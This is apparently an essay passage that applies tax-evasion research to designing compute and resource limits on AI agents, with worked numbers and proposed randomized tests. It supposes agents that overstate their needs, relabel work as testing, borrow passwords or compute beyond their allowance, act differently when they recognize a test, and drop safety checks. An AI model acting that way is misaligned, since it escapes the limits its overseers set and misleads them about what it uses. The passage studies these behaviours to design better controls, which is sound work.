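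In most years from 2006 to 2010, a typical company in Pakistan paid either 35% of its profit or 0.5% of its turnover, whichever was larger. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers describe a company whose true profit is 3% of its sales. If its sales are $1 million, it owes $10,500 in profit tax. It can cut that to $5,000 by inventing about $15,700 of costs, which lowers its reported profit to 1.43% of sales. Inventing more costs would save it nothing, because it would still owe $5,000 in turnover tax.

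Tax returns show a large cluster of companies at 1.43%. The cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax, and moved to 2.86% when the government doubled the rate in 2010. Changes in production can't plausibly explain the cluster, because the turnover tax takes only half a cent per dollar of sales. Output would need an elasticity of 134 to produce a cluster that large. The companies filled in as many of the tax return's 42 cost lines as before, so they weren't just neglecting to report costs that no longer affected their tax.

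Best and colleagues conclude that the turnover tax reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. The reduction was about 15–17% for newer, smaller companies with a lower profit tax rate, and for larger companies in 2010.

The model, fitted to the Pakistani data, suggests that replacing the profit tax with a 0.5% turnover tax would raise 74% more revenue without reducing companies' total after-tax profits. However, the researchers assumed how strongly production responds to tax rather than measuring it. The 74% figure also leaves out effects along the supply chain. If a spinner sells yarn to a weaver, who sells cloth to a tailor, a turnover tax applies to the yarn's value three times.

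*Vertical Integration and Production Inefficiency* (Hansen, Miller and Weber, 2021) measured the production lost to a tax on Washington State's legal cannabis industry. Until July 2015, the state took 25% of sales at each stage of the supply chain. It then switched to a 37% tax on retail sales alone, which raised about the same revenue, and production rose by 23%. The old tax was broader, but growers could avoid one layer of it by processing their own crop, and some said they had to invest in processing equipment they didn't want.

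This was a before-and-after comparison in one young industry, with no other state as a control. But the legislature passed the change only days before it took effect, so businesses had little time to prepare. Washington's rate was fifty times Pakistan's, so the loss in Pakistan was probably much smaller.

A broad tax can still do less damage than a higher rate on a narrow one. Honduras introduced a minimum tax of 1.5% of revenue for larger companies in 2014. Lobel, Scot and Zúniga (2022), in *Corporate Taxation and Evasion Responses*, use a model to estimate that it increased tax revenue by up to 30% and reduced profits by 10%. Raising the same amount through a higher profit tax would have reduced profits by 20%, largely because companies would have spent more on evasion.

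The resources an agent needs for its task correspond to a business's costs. A designer can penalize only the surplus, as a profit tax does, or everything the agent holds, as a turnover tax does. Suppose an agent holds 40 units for a task that needs 30. A 40% penalty on the surplus takes 4 units' worth of value. But if the designer relies on the agent to report how much the task needs, the agent can claim 38 units and reduce the penalty to 0.8. A 10% penalty on all 40 units also takes 4, and the agent can't reduce it by exaggerating its needs. However, an agent that really needs all 40 units faces the same penalty, so some useful tasks will no longer be worth doing.

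Pakistan kept this distortion small by taxing turnover at one-seventieth of the profit tax rate. A very low tax rate can still raise money if the base is large, but a very low penalty does little to restrain an agent. A 10% penalty gives the agent only a quarter as much reason to give up a surplus unit as a 40% penalty would. If the designer raises the penalty on everything to 40%, the loss of useful work could be closer to the distortion in Washington than to the one in Pakistan.

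It may be better to keep the deduction for the power a task needs but get the estimate of that power from a source other than the agent. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose having separate models predict how much power a task requires, and those predictions could serve as the estimate. This would work like third-party reporting of a salary, where the employer reports what a worker earned.

Washington's experience also suggests counting each unit only once. If a limit counted compute both when an agent passed it to a subagent and when the subagent used it, the agent would have a reason to do the work itself, even when a specialized subagent would do it better.

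### Exemptions worth keeping

Some tax deductions exist to encourage people to do things that benefit others. Germany has more than 500 deductions, including ones for donations, child care and professional training.

Doerrenberg, Peichl and Siegloch (2017), in *The elasticity of taxable income in the presence of deduction possibilities*, studied German tax reforms between 2001 and 2008. They estimated an elasticity of 0.54 to 0.68 for taxable income and about −0.9 for deductions, which means that people deduct less when they keep more of each extra euro.

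As with missing income that goes to charity, a benefit to others reduces the waste from a tax increase, which becomes

t × (fall in taxable income) − (benefit to others per deducted dollar) × (rise in deductions).

For example, suppose the household whose tax rate rises from 30% to 31% deducts $10,000 of donations rather than mortgage interest. The share it keeps falls by 1.4%, so with the German elasticity it donates about $129 more. If each of those dollars brings other people an extra benefit of 70 cents, the waste falls by $90, from $193 to $103.

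The researchers measured how much deductions respond to tax rates, but not how much good the deductions do. They argue that nearly every deduction benefits other people or has future benefits, but accept that some also lead people to buy too much of something. The size of the response is also uncertain. An earlier draft, *Sufficient Statistic or Not?* (2014), put the elasticity of deductions at −2.8.

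Agents also use resources in ways that protect other people. An agent may test a program before installing it, keep a detailed log or ask a second model to check its work. These precautions use tokens and compute, and an agent under pressure to save them may cut the precautions first, because the task can look finished without them. A limit that counts every token could therefore make an agent less careful. Under the earlier rule for strictness, t = h × (1 − r), a use of resources that causes no harm should face no penalty, and one that prevents harm should earn a credit.

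But an agent could misuse any exemption. If compute for testing doesn't count toward its limit, the agent has a reason to describe other work as testing. The German draft suggests that exemptions are safest when third parties report the exempt amounts. Deductions for the costs of earning an income, which third parties are more likely to report, hardly responded to tax rates, with an elasticity of −0.08. Other deductions, which people mostly report themselves, had an elasticity of −3.2. A company could similarly run the tests itself, on machines the agent doesn't control, and leave that compute out of the count.

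### A choice among three measures

A designer has to weigh these costs against the power that a broader measure removes. The agent from the earlier example has 100 units without a cap. A cap of 40 on owned compute reduces its power by 5 units, and a cap of 40 on owned and rented compute reduces it by 35. A third measure that also counted borrowed compute would reduce it by 55 rather than the full 60, because the agent would still find 5 units elsewhere. The three measures cost $1,000, $5,000 and $20,000 a year, including record-keeping, lost work and lost benefits to others.

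| What the limit counts | Fall in power | Cost | Net benefit if a unit is worth 0.5 | Net benefit if a unit is worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned compute | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Owned and rented compute | 35 | 5 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| Owned, rented and borrowed compute | 55 | 20 | 7.5 | 62.5 |

If removing a unit of the agent's power is worth $500, the designer should count only owned and rented compute. If it is worth $1,500, the designer should count borrowed compute too. Counting borrowed compute removes another 20 units and costs another $15,000, so it is worthwhile when removing a unit is worth more than $15,000/20, or $750.

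At a value of 0.5, the broadest measure is still worth more than it costs, but a designer who adopted it for that reason alone would end up 5 worse off than with the middle one. As in the tax model, the choice depends on whether the last step in broadening is worth its added cost.

Counting only owned compute is never the best choice in this example. It beats the middle measure only if a unit is worth less than 4/30 (about 0.13), and below that value neither measure is worth having. The least burdensome measure can therefore be a poor choice even for a designer who cares little about the agent's power.

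In Kopczuk and Slemrod's model, a more egalitarian society should have a broader tax base. Here, the value placed on removing a unit of power corresponds to egalitarianism. A company whose agent sorts photographs might set that value at 0.5, and a hospital whose agent handles patient records might set it at 1.5. The hospital should then choose a broader measure than the company, even if their agents behave identically. Each needs to know only whether its value is above or below 0.75.

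The example keeps the cap at 40, but a designer could tighten it. If the agent can never borrow more than 25 units, a cap of 20 on owned and rented compute leaves it with at most 45 units. That is the same maximum as under the broadest measure, and nobody has to record what the agent borrows. This is riskier if the designer isn't sure of the 25-unit limit, because a tighter cap gives the agent more reason to look for other things to borrow. If the harm begins at 60 units, as in the earlier example of an agent copying itself, only the broadest of the three measures keeps the agent below that threshold with the cap at 40.

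The choice is sensitive to how much avoidance remains. If the broadest measure reduced the agent's power by 45 units instead of 55, it would be worth adopting only if each unit of reduction were worth more than 1.5, twice the earlier figure.

### Estimating avoidance in tests

A designer can vary an agent's limit at random, as the government in Kananga varied its property tax. The designer would do several hundred test runs on similar tasks with the same model and tools, randomly set the penalty at 20% or 36% for each run, and record both the resources the measure counts and the agent's total resources. Each run should start from a clean copy of the system, so that no agent can use a key left by an earlier one. Some runs should have no limit, to separate avoidance from overreach. The designer would then broaden the measure and repeat the test.

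The average results might look like this:

| Measure | Penalty | Counted units | Uncounted units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20% | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Narrow | 36% | 64 | 22 | 86 |
| Broad | 20% | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Broad | 36% | 72 | 8 | 80 |

With the narrow measure, the stricter penalty leads the agent to give up 16 counted units and gain 12 uncounted ones, so the replacement rate is 0.75. The share of value the agent keeps and its counted resources both fall by 20%, so the elasticity is about 1, of which 0.75 is avoidance. With the broad measure, the agent gives up 8 counted units and gains 3 uncounted ones, so the replacement rate is about 0.38. The elasticity is about 0.5, of which 0.19 is avoidance. Broadening the measure cuts the avoidance elasticity by about three-quarters.

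If the designer tests the broad measure months after the narrow one, a change in the model or its tools could affect the results, much as other changes in the 1980s complicate studies of the 1986 tax reform. It is safer to test both at the same time and assign them at random. The penalty must also affect what the agent does. An agent that was never trained with the penalty may ignore it, in which case the designer should vary a cap instead.

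These totals include only resources that somebody records. Hansen and colleagues could measure Washington's cannabis production because the state tracked every plant from seed to sale and audited growers and processors about four times a year. Few companies are likely to track an agent's borrowing so thoroughly. As a check, the designer can give the agent a task that should be impossible with the recorded resources. If the agent completes the task, it may be using a resource that nobody recorded.

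An agent may also behave differently under test. If it recognizes the test, it might respect the limit's purpose there but ignore it in real use, or disregard it more often during the test because it thinks nothing is at stake. Test systems probably also offer fewer ways around the limit, since they have no colleagues whose passwords the agent could borrow. In Kananga, the owners received real tax bills and few knew that fees varied. A designer could come closer to those conditions by slightly varying the limits on agents already in use, as long as even the loosest limit is safe.

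Short tests can miss slow responses. In Washington, Hansen and colleagues estimated how strongly the tax encouraged growers and processors to combine. The elasticity was −0.15 among existing businesses just after the reform, but −0.39 in the long run, estimated from new businesses that had not yet bought their equipment. An agent that keeps its memory and accounts from week to week might similarly build up shelters that an hour-long test would not reveal.

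Finally, a test can miss rare behavior. If no agent borrows anything in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company with 1,000 similar agents would then have to allow for about ten that borrow, and the test would not show how much they could get.
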